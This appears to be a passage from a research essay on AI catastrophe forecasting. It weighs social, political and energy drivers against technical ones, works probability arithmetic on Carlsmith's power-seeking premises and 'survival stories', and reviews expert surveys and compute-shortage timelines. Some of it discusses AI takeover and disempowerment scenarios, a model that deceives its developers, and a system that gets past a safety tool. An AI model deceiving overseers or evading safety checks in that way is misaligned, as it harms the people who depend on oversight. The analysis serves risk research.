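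Technical predictions also seem more reliable than social ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but most of its predictions about society pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. This is only one forecaster's record, but it gives scenario writers a reason to be cautious about adding detailed politics.

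A mechanism found in every future may be disastrous in only a few of them. A model with a hidden flaw might do little harm where inspectors can switch it off, and enormous harm where it runs the power grid. Describing only the flaw explains how a catastrophe could start, but gives little reason to think it would get far. The failed social predictions are a reason for planners to try several guesses about society instead of one, rather than evidence that society is unimportant.

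Another advantage of technical claims is that researchers can test them now, for example by giving a model a reason to deceive its developers and seeing what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay lends some unexpected support here by describing catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. It compares this to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. No measurement can do the same for the chance of nuclear war. If misalignment is more like the asteroid, technical research is worth doing even for people who doubt the danger.

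But a technical test can mislead if it leaves out the setting in which people will use the system. The same essay describes a tool by the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This flaw was technical, but the tests failed to reveal it because they didn't reproduce what a doctor would know at the time.

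### Who studies the rest?

Focusing on technical mechanisms is a sensible division of labour only if others study the economic, institutional and material conditions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics, the power of big technology companies or people's ability to act. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a similar complaint about speculative books and essays on artificial general intelligence, which it says often treat the technology as something that will dissolve human institutions.

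The finding by Bareis and colleagues seems to conflict with the coding tables above, in which economic and political drivers are common, but the samples differ. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, and they excluded forum posts such as *What failure looks like*. They also openly criticise the attention that existential risk receives. Their review is good evidence of a gap in the academic literature, but not in the best-known scenarios.

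### Societies that do not resist

Jedlička's criticism is more surprising because it concerns the gradual scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, which already include a lot about society. Jedlička still considers them essentially determinist, because their feedback loops only reinforce the risk and their societies move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, harm from AI could also lead people to restrict it, which would reduce the harm.

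The coding supports the point about feedback, at least for Kasirzadeh's scenario, where the non-technical drivers all accelerate the catastrophe. The claim that people are passive fits that scenario less well, because they do riot, though only after the blackouts. The scenario has no organised resistance early enough to change how companies and governments use AI.

Jedlička suggests several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual scenario. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, voters may blame AI for redundancies that bad management caused, and their anger will have the same political effect as if AI had caused them. Such beliefs can lead to mobilisation, in which people organise to act on them,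 and to countermobilisation by their opponents. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence.

Institutions matter too. Early decisions limit later ones because they become hard to reverse, an effect called path dependence. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single width replace more than twenty others. AI developers are now making comparable choices about training data and whether to release their models for anyone to download. Jedlička calls the lasting results of such choices "foundational imprints" and gives the example of Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions in line with government rules.

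Political systems may also respond to AI differently. The European Union's welfare states and labour protections could cushion job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control the use of AI and public debate about it. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

The remaining mechanisms are psychological. People can become attached to AI systems that seem attentive and always available. In one study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. Reactance, the urge to recover a threatened freedom, might instead lead people to rebel against an AI system that constantly watches or corrects them.

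Only some of these mechanisms count as brakes under the coding rule. Reactance and protest might slow AI down, but attachment and a powerful bloc of loyalists would speed it up, and path dependence could preserve either a safe choice or a dangerous one. Jedlička shows that there are more possible futures than the gradual scenarios describe. That makes disempowerment less likely only if the brakes are stronger than the mechanisms that speed AI up, and the paper has no way to measure that.

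### Social singularity and the Luddites

These mechanisms lead to what Jedlička calls the social singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting that threshold to arrive. Suppose a parliament closes every large data centre because voters believe superintelligence is a year away. The law would change the course of AI even if the voters were wrong, and it could keep their prediction from coming true. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect AI development, deployment or governance, so ordinary protests or a delayed regulation would not qualify.

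The idea partly answers the speed argument, since expectations can spread before AI has changed most people's lives. METR's assessment led to a small example within days, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. But the idea is hard to test. Jedlička allows that a social singularity might stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, and says its timing is hard to predict.

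Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. They lost, and mechanised production spread. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but argues that workers threatened by AI are better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. Many Luddites were also skilled craftsmen, so the difference is not obvious. In the railway example, politics determined the width of the tracks, but railways still spread.

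Nuclear power, which Carlsmith also cites, is a better precedent for Jedlička's case. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the backlash against it was strong because people near the plants bore the consequences of accidents. Resistance can therefore redirect a technology, at least when the danger is visible and local. A resistance movement can also count as a driver without winning outright, since even a year's delay could be enough time to find a dangerous model's flaw.

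Kulveit and colleagues make the strong reply that people will have much less to withhold in a strike or a revolt once AI does their jobs. According to Jedlička, they also expect that security forces strengthened by AI would hold back a revolution. On this account, the Luddites had more leverage than people replaced by AI will have, because the mills still needed workers.

The reply is weaker for the years before AI has replaced most workers. Screenwriters could strike over AI in 2023 because studios still needed scripts. People who organise while governments and employers depend on them might win laws that outlast their bargaining power, although a government that no longer needed them might repeal those laws. The outcome depends on whether people organise before they lose that power, and neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues can show whether they will.

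### Where the two sides disagree

Evidence could do most to settle the disagreement about the speed of AI progress. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, a war or a financial crash could still change the outcome, but an ageing population would have little time to affect it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that decades pass between invention and impact, almost any social force could matter. METR's finding favours the faster view of research at AI companies, but it does not measure how quickly the rest of the economy changes.

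People also disagree about whether social forces shape what AI can do, or only how people use it. Chinese models' refusals suggest that politics can affect a model's behaviour, but not that it determines whether a model could take over the world. Cotra's calculation gives a stronger reason to think that society affects capability, because two of its inputs, computing power for training and for experiments, require money, electricity and permission to build. By the formula above, if computing power for experiments fell by half, labour would have to double to keep research output the same. AI might supply that extra labour, so a shortage of computing power would not necessarily stop progress. But an author who assumes steady progress is also assuming something about lenders, power grids and governments.

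Finally, scenarios have different purposes. DeepMind's safety team wanted to choose research projects, and a technical account may be enough for that. *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, so leaving out a force that could delay or prevent the outcome would be a mistake even if the technical story were correct. Governments preparing for a catastrophe have the most reason to include non-technical forces, because they can change budgets, power grids and laws far more easily than they can change how a model learns.

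## How much can leaving out a driver shift a probability estimate?

Leaving one driving force out of a careful estimate probably shifts it by less than the difference between two experts' estimates. A brake with a 30% chance of happening can cut the estimated risk by at most 30%, such as from 10% to 7%. An accelerant, or several drivers together, can raise the risk by much more. Beyond this arithmetic, psychologists have measured how a list of causes affects people's judgments of whatever is not on the list.

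### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks they have little experience of, such as a nuclear accident, and someone has to choose which causes to include as branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three published in 1978 on what happens when branches are missing.

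In one experiment, college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". One group saw the full tree. A second group saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. The students imagined 100 delayed trips and divided them among the branches they saw. The instructions warned all three groups that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

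Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of a car's failures to start under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree left out those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems". Their figure only doubled, so about four fifths of the 39% went to the three branches that remained. In a follow-up study, people with a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

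Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, did find that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

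- **Availability.** People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that is not on the page comes to mind less easily.
- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit more than one branch. A corroded cable, for example, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so people may file a missing cause under a branch they can see.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

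Availability was the main cause of the effect, and ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of it, although people did have clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

For AI scenarios, this suggests that a note admitting the list of drivers is incomplete won't help much. The students had such a warning and still underestimated what was missing. Someone who reads a scenario without a recession will probably give recessions too little weight, even if the author says in a footnote that one could happen.

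However, the experiment does not show whether an AI estimate would be too high or too low. Every branch of a fault tree is a cause of failure, so removing branches makes failure seem less likely. But some of the drivers missing from AI scenarios would make catastrophe less likely, and leaving those out makes it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues also compared the groups with each other, not with repair records, so the students with the full tree may have been wrong too.

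### When more detail misleads

An obvious remedy is to write richer scenarios with more driving forces in them. But extra detail can cause the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every future that contains both events also contains B.

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake among professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

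"A debt crisis closes the inspectorate, and AI takes control by 2035" is easier to picture than "AI takes control by 2035" and may feel more likely. It cannot be more likely, because it requires the debt crisis and the closure as well as the takeover. *AI 2027* includes dates, spending figures and a theft by Chinese spies, and each of these details makes that exact story less probable, however plausible it sounds.

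A single scenario can therefore make its own path to catastrophe seem too likely and make other paths harder to think of. Adding more drivers to the same story would solve neither problem. An estimate needs a separate branch for each possibility, with its own probability.

### The law of total probability

The law of total probability is the rule for combining such branches. Let C stand for a catastrophe and d for one possible state of a driver, such as "fiscal crisis" or "no fiscal crisis". Then

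P(C) = Σ P(d) × P(C | d)

P(C | d) is the probability of catastrophe if the driver is in state d, and Σ means adding up the results for all the states.

Leaving a driver out of a written scenario doesn't by itself make the estimate wrong if the assessor has already averaged over that driver. Someone who puts the risk at 10% after years of thinking about elections, recessions and wars may have taken them into account without writing any of them down. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to doubt that people do this fully, even in their own field.

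In the other situation, the driver makes no difference once the included factors are fixed. Suppose a model already specifies whether a company tests its AI system properly. If a recession matters only because it leads to worse testing, adding it to the model changes nothing. But the assessor still needs the right probability of proper testing, which may depend on how likely a recession is. CFG relies on this kind of reasoning when it leaves "upstream" factors, such as a public backlash, out of its scenarios.

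When neither condition holds, the size of the error depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability that the driver occurs, and let r be the risk of catastrophe with it divided by the risk without it. Then

P(C) = P(C | no d) × (1 + p × (r − 1))

For a brake, r is between 0 and 1. A perfect brake, with r = 0, multiplies the risk by 1 − p, so a brake with a 30% chance of happening can remove at most 30% of the risk. The only limit on an accelerant is that the risk can't exceed 100%. An accelerant with the same 30% chance of happening would double the total risk if it made catastrophe about 4.3 times as likely.

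### A worked example

Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI are a convenient test because he published a probability for each: 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95. Their product is about 5.1%.

Suppose we add a 30% chance of a legitimacy crisis, in which a large part of the public stops accepting that companies and governments have the right to develop and use advanced AI. Suppose also that Carlsmith's own figures describe a world without this crisis. The numbers for the crisis are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

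The crisis could reduce the risk by weakening the incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems. If customers boycott AI and voters punish its supporters, the probability of the second premise, that these incentives will be strong, might fall from 0.80 to 0.50. But the crisis could also increase the risk by making the fifth premise more likely, that some AI systems' power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is disempowered. A government that people no longer trust may find it harder to stop such a system, so the probability of this premise might rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

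| Effect of the crisis | Premise 2 in a crisis | Premise 5 in a crisis | Risk in a crisis | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Weaker incentives | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Weaker response | 0.80 | 0.60 | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4.8% | 5.0% |

If the crisis has both effects, the total hardly changes because they nearly cancel out. An author who left the crisis out would get almost the right number but miss useful information. A government that knew about both effects could try to keep the first and prevent the second, for example by protecting its emergency services from the loss of trust.

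An assessor can easily combine the premises wrongly by averaging each one over the two worlds and then multiplying the averages. In this example, the second premise averages 0.71 and the fifth 0.46, and the product is 5.2% instead of 5.0%. The error arises because each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. If there are strong incentives to deploy dangerous AI, a legitimacy crisis is less likely to be under way, and its probability falls from 30% to about 21%. The fifth premise should therefore be about 0.44. The difference is tiny here, but it grows when a driver strongly affects several premises.

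If Carlsmith had already allowed for a legitimacy crisis, adding it again would count it twice. The total would stay at 5.1%, which would be a weighted average of the risk with and without a crisis. If a crisis affected only incentives, the risk would be about 5.8% without one and 3.6% with one. He discusses public backlash, new laws and bans, so he probably allowed for at least some of this.

A single driver of this size matters less than Carlsmith's own change of mind, which roughly doubled his estimate. Several drivers together could matter more than one. If four independent brakes each had the same effect on the total as the weaker incentives in the table, they would reduce the risk from 5.1% to about 3.2%. Real brakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A financial crash could both stop data centre construction and turn the public against AI, so an assessor who treated these two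 effects as independent would overestimate the chance that at least one occurs.

### A model with a social brake

Most threat models start from the way things go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive, which forces them to give at least one social brake a probability of its own. They describe four survival stories:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
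2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the stories before it failed. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a loss of meaningful choice, and the period is a few thousand years.

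Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary assessors. The last column below shows the risk when the social brake is removed by setting the chance of a successful ban to zero and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Assessor | Chance that a ban works | Risk with the ban | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
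| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The more confidence an assessor has in a ban, the more leaving it out distorts the estimate. The omission multiplies the strong optimist's risk estimate by ten but raises the pessimist's by only about a ninth. Even so, the assessors' estimates differ from each other by far more than omitting a ban would change any one of them.

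Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to an AI ban. People do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, governments and companies badly want what it can do, and anyone who stops alone lets competitors get ahead. An accident could help overcome the first and third obstacles, but only if it was large, AI had clearly caused it, and a small technical fix could not have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster, for example, ended the development of airships. However, people have banned neither cars, which kill more than a million people a year, nor the main sources of air pollution, which kills roughly seven million.

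Whether society stops AI development also depends on the technical safety work. In one of the paper's examples, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is frightened enough to stop AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. Without the tool, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. An assessor therefore can't estimate the technical and social chances separately and then multiply them. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing any particular accident may still be worth it.

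The only social brake in the model is a ban that lasts thousands of years, so the eighteen-month delay in the invented story about the AI company would not count. A financial crash or an electricity shortage doesn't fit any of the four stories either, because a technical plateau has to come from scientific barriers rather than a lack of money. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that assessors could add a fifth category for "other survival stories". If that category had a 10% chance of success after the other four had failed, the alignment fan's risk would fall from 21.6% to 19.4%. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people would give such a catch-all category too low a probability.

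### Which events would change forecasters' minds?

Researchers can also ask people directly what would change their estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of prediction) between May 2022 and October 2023. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate.

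McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen. The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly not happen scores low. In the worked example above, a forecaster who starts at 4.6% would drop to 3.2% after learning that a legitimacy crisis was certain, and rise to 5.1% after learning that there would not be one.

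These five questions scored highest in a comparison with popular questions from two forecasting platforms:

| Event | Share of the maximum possible score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale, and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in one country of basic rights or property | 3.55% |
| Deep learning earns a given amount of revenue | 1.68% |
| AI developers have to disable a system that seeks power | 1.59% |
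| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

Some of these events are not purely technical. The top question depends partly on how people respond to a disaster. The second includes cases in which AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Revenue is an economic measure. But all five concern AI, its effects or the dangers it might add to, and none is about a force that begins outside AI, such as a recession, an energy shortage or an ageing population.

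Social, political and economic questions made up 24% of the set, compared with 33% of the popular platform questions. A platform question about restrictions on computing power, which could be an important political brake, scored only 0.13%. The forecasters may have thought that such restrictions would make little difference, or that they already knew whether to expect them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

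Eight forecasters are too few to settle which drivers matter. The interviews may also have had the same weakness as the pruned fault trees, because the experts could name only the events that came to mind. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the participants expected the answer to one of their best short-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap. A single omitted driver is unlikely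 to explain a gap as large as the one between the two groups.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

Non-technical risks rank much higher in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey by MIT researchers and their colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but each expert judged the severity only of risks within their expertise. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

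If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average see at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities came first at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. Three were at about 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at about 11% (power centralization, and inequality and unemployment).

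Three of those five belong to the repository's socioeconomic and environmental group, so these experts do not see AI risk as purely technical. They also rated competitive dynamics among the three most severe risks, although few of the repository's entries cover it.

But the percentages depend heavily on what "catastrophic" means. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "the collapse of democratic norms or privacy" (MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The financial threshold is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Carlsmith's fourth premise uses a figure ten times as high, and his argument needs two further premises to reach an existential catastrophe.

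Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. At $100 billion over five years, a risk that costs the world a little over $20 billion a year would qualify if the losses were added up. It is much easier to see how data centres' energy use could cost $100 billion by 2030 than how it could kill a million people. The financial threshold therefore probably explains much of the 12% for environmental harm, and perhaps much of the 11% for inequality and unemployment.

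A comparison with forecasting tournaments supports the same conclusion. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the figures in their own study. One reason is the stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament required about 800 million deaths. The participants also differed. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

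The definition can't explain everything, because all 24 risks had the same thresholds and six still came out below 10%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the thresholds may be easier to picture for attacks and weapons than for gradual social change, in which case the figure for inequality could be too low. The final percentages don't separate the kinds of harm, so we can't tell how many experts were thinking of money and how many of deaths.

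The study takes its focus on harms from the repository, so even a perfect definition would leave a gap. We can't infer from an 11% chance that AI leads to catastrophic inequality whether an unequal society is more likely to lose control of its AI systems. Researchers would have to ask the same experts for two probabilities of losing control, one if inequality is high and one if it is low.

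## Would energy and environmental limits change how plausible the pathways look?

Shortages of electricity and chips could delay a fast AI takeover by a few months to a few years, but they probably wouldn't prevent one. Over several decades, these shortages ease as countries build power stations and factories, while damage from climate change grows and could make governments more dependent on AI. In the six threat models coded above, a lack of electricity never holds back AI developers, so the models' timing depends on there being enough of it, an assumption that is unstated in most of them.

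### From electricity to capability

A model's capability depends partly on computing power, or compute, which comes from chips in data centres. The chips need electricity, and they need cooling because almost all of that electricity turns into heat. A developer must have chips, electricity and cooling at the same time.

The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. Consumption at data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

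Getting enough power to one place on time is harder. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including data centres, are stalled in queues for a grid connection, and that reforms could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly enough for a million American homes. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but even a fraction of them would strain the grid.

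Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by building gas power stations beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site that relies on its own gas supply has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. The agency therefore doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power large data centres.

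More electricity would not relieve the shortage of memory chips. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. The shortage developed within about six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

Cooling is a more local problem. A single rack of AI servers can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, and many data centres remove heat by evaporating water. In a dry region, a company can install a sealed system that uses much less water but usually more electricity, or it can build elsewhere. Water limits therefore probably have more effect on where companies build than on how much compute they end up with.

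Events in 2026 have partly tested whether high energy prices slow the growth of electricity demand. War in the Middle East disrupted the gas market and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions, yet the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that global demand will grow by 3.6% this year, faster than in 2025, partly because of data centres. Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost compared with the chips, so its owner can pay much more for power before it makes sense to leave the chips idle. Lacking a grid connection would constrain a data centre much more than high prices would.

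### What a slowdown in compute would mean

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

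Training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while because developers train for longer and buy a larger share of the world's chips, but both methods have limits. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects the leading developers to reach that point around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top companies could take up much more of the world's supply within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world's supply grows, which would be very hard to speed up because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

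If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to increase a hundredfold is

years = ln(100) / ln(g)

A hundredfold rise takes about 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth and about 6.6 years at twofold growth. Using Epoch AI's figures, it takes about 2.9 years at the current growth rate of training compute and about 5 years at the growth rate of chip sales.

Training methods improve too, so this does not imply a 3.3-year delay in the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that better algorithms make the same compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. Cotra's calculation multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, and the product is known as "effective compute".

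The table applies the 3.5 figure to a hundredfold rise. The last row accounts for researchers needing compute to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress.

| What has to rise a hundredfold | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows twofold a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Effective compute, if algorithms improve at the same rate regardless | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 0.6 years |
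| Effective compute, if algorithmic progress slows in step with compute | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |

So the same shortage could cost an AI developer seven months or nearly two years, depending on how much algorithmic research relies on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues defend the assumption behind the last row. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, new algorithms come only from experiments that use compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead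 of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

The model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving algorithms without more chips, yet this is the possibility that matters most for a fast takeover. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, but the result hardly changes, with halved compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, they assume that the research staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, whereas Cotra estimates that AI has already multiplied Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. METR's finding that computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between compute growth and time-horizon growth. The true delay in the example is therefore probably between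 those in the second and third rows.

### Moving chips from one use to another

Developers can also protect their research by taking chips away from other uses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model from October 2026, an AI company divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The main scenario gives half to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. As in Cotra's formula, research speed rises with the square root of compute.

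Suppose this company suddenly loses half its chips. If it divides the rest in the same proportions as before, its capability research slows by about 29%. If it gives every remaining chip to capability research, that research doesn't slow. A real company could turn away some of its customers but not all of them, since they help pay for the chips.

A company short of chips could also take them from safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model, in which compute moved into capability research comes out of customer services or safety. In the example, ending all safety research would speed up capability research by only about 5%. A company afraid of falling behind might do it anyway, and the shortage would then make AI more dangerous while barely changing when it arrives.

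Both models also assume that research gets faster with the same compute as AI improves. It is ten times as fast once AI outperforms the best experts in every field as it is when AI has only automated machine learning engineering. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold gain is enough to make up for losing 99% of the compute used for research. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but if it is even roughly right, a compute shortage would delay the early stages of automated research much more than the later ones.

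### Brake and accelerant

Scarcity of chips or electricity slows the use of AI as well as its training. Thousands of copies of a model can't do research, run companies or write malware without chips to run on. Agents and reasoning models can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation, so a tight supply would limit how much work people could hand over to them. However, the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continues, the electricity that supports a thousand agents one year could support ten thousand equally capable agents the next, so the supply would have to shrink quickly to keep the number of agents the same.

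Scarcity also favours whoever can pay. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of published research, reports that rising requirements for compute and capital make it harder for universities and small organisations to take part in advanced AI, concentrating capability in a few large firms. Spending figures are consistent with this. The capital expenditure of five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and is now larger than the world's investment in oil and gas production. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The leading companies have kept growing through the shortages, though they depend on lenders, which is a separate weakness.

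Concentration increases the risk in scenarios where a company or a government uses AI to seize power, because fewer rivals could stop it. But it could reduce the risk in scenarios with a treaty, because inspectors would find it much easier to check a few dozen enormous sites than thousands of small ones. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite.

Armed forces or saboteurs could also attack large sites by destroying their electrical transformers, which they can do without understanding a rival's algorithms. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Fear of such attacks might restrain a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could give researchers more time to solve the technical and social problems of advanced AI. It regards cooperation as the safer complement to deterrence, partly because it could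 reduce the risk of military escalation. An attack that delayed one country's AI programme by a year could start a war in which both countries hand more decisions to AI systems.

A shortage can also speed up a race without armed conflict, as in CFG's *Arms race* scenario. It slows AI development overall only if it delays the next training run more than it intensifies the rivalry.

### Climate change as a stressor

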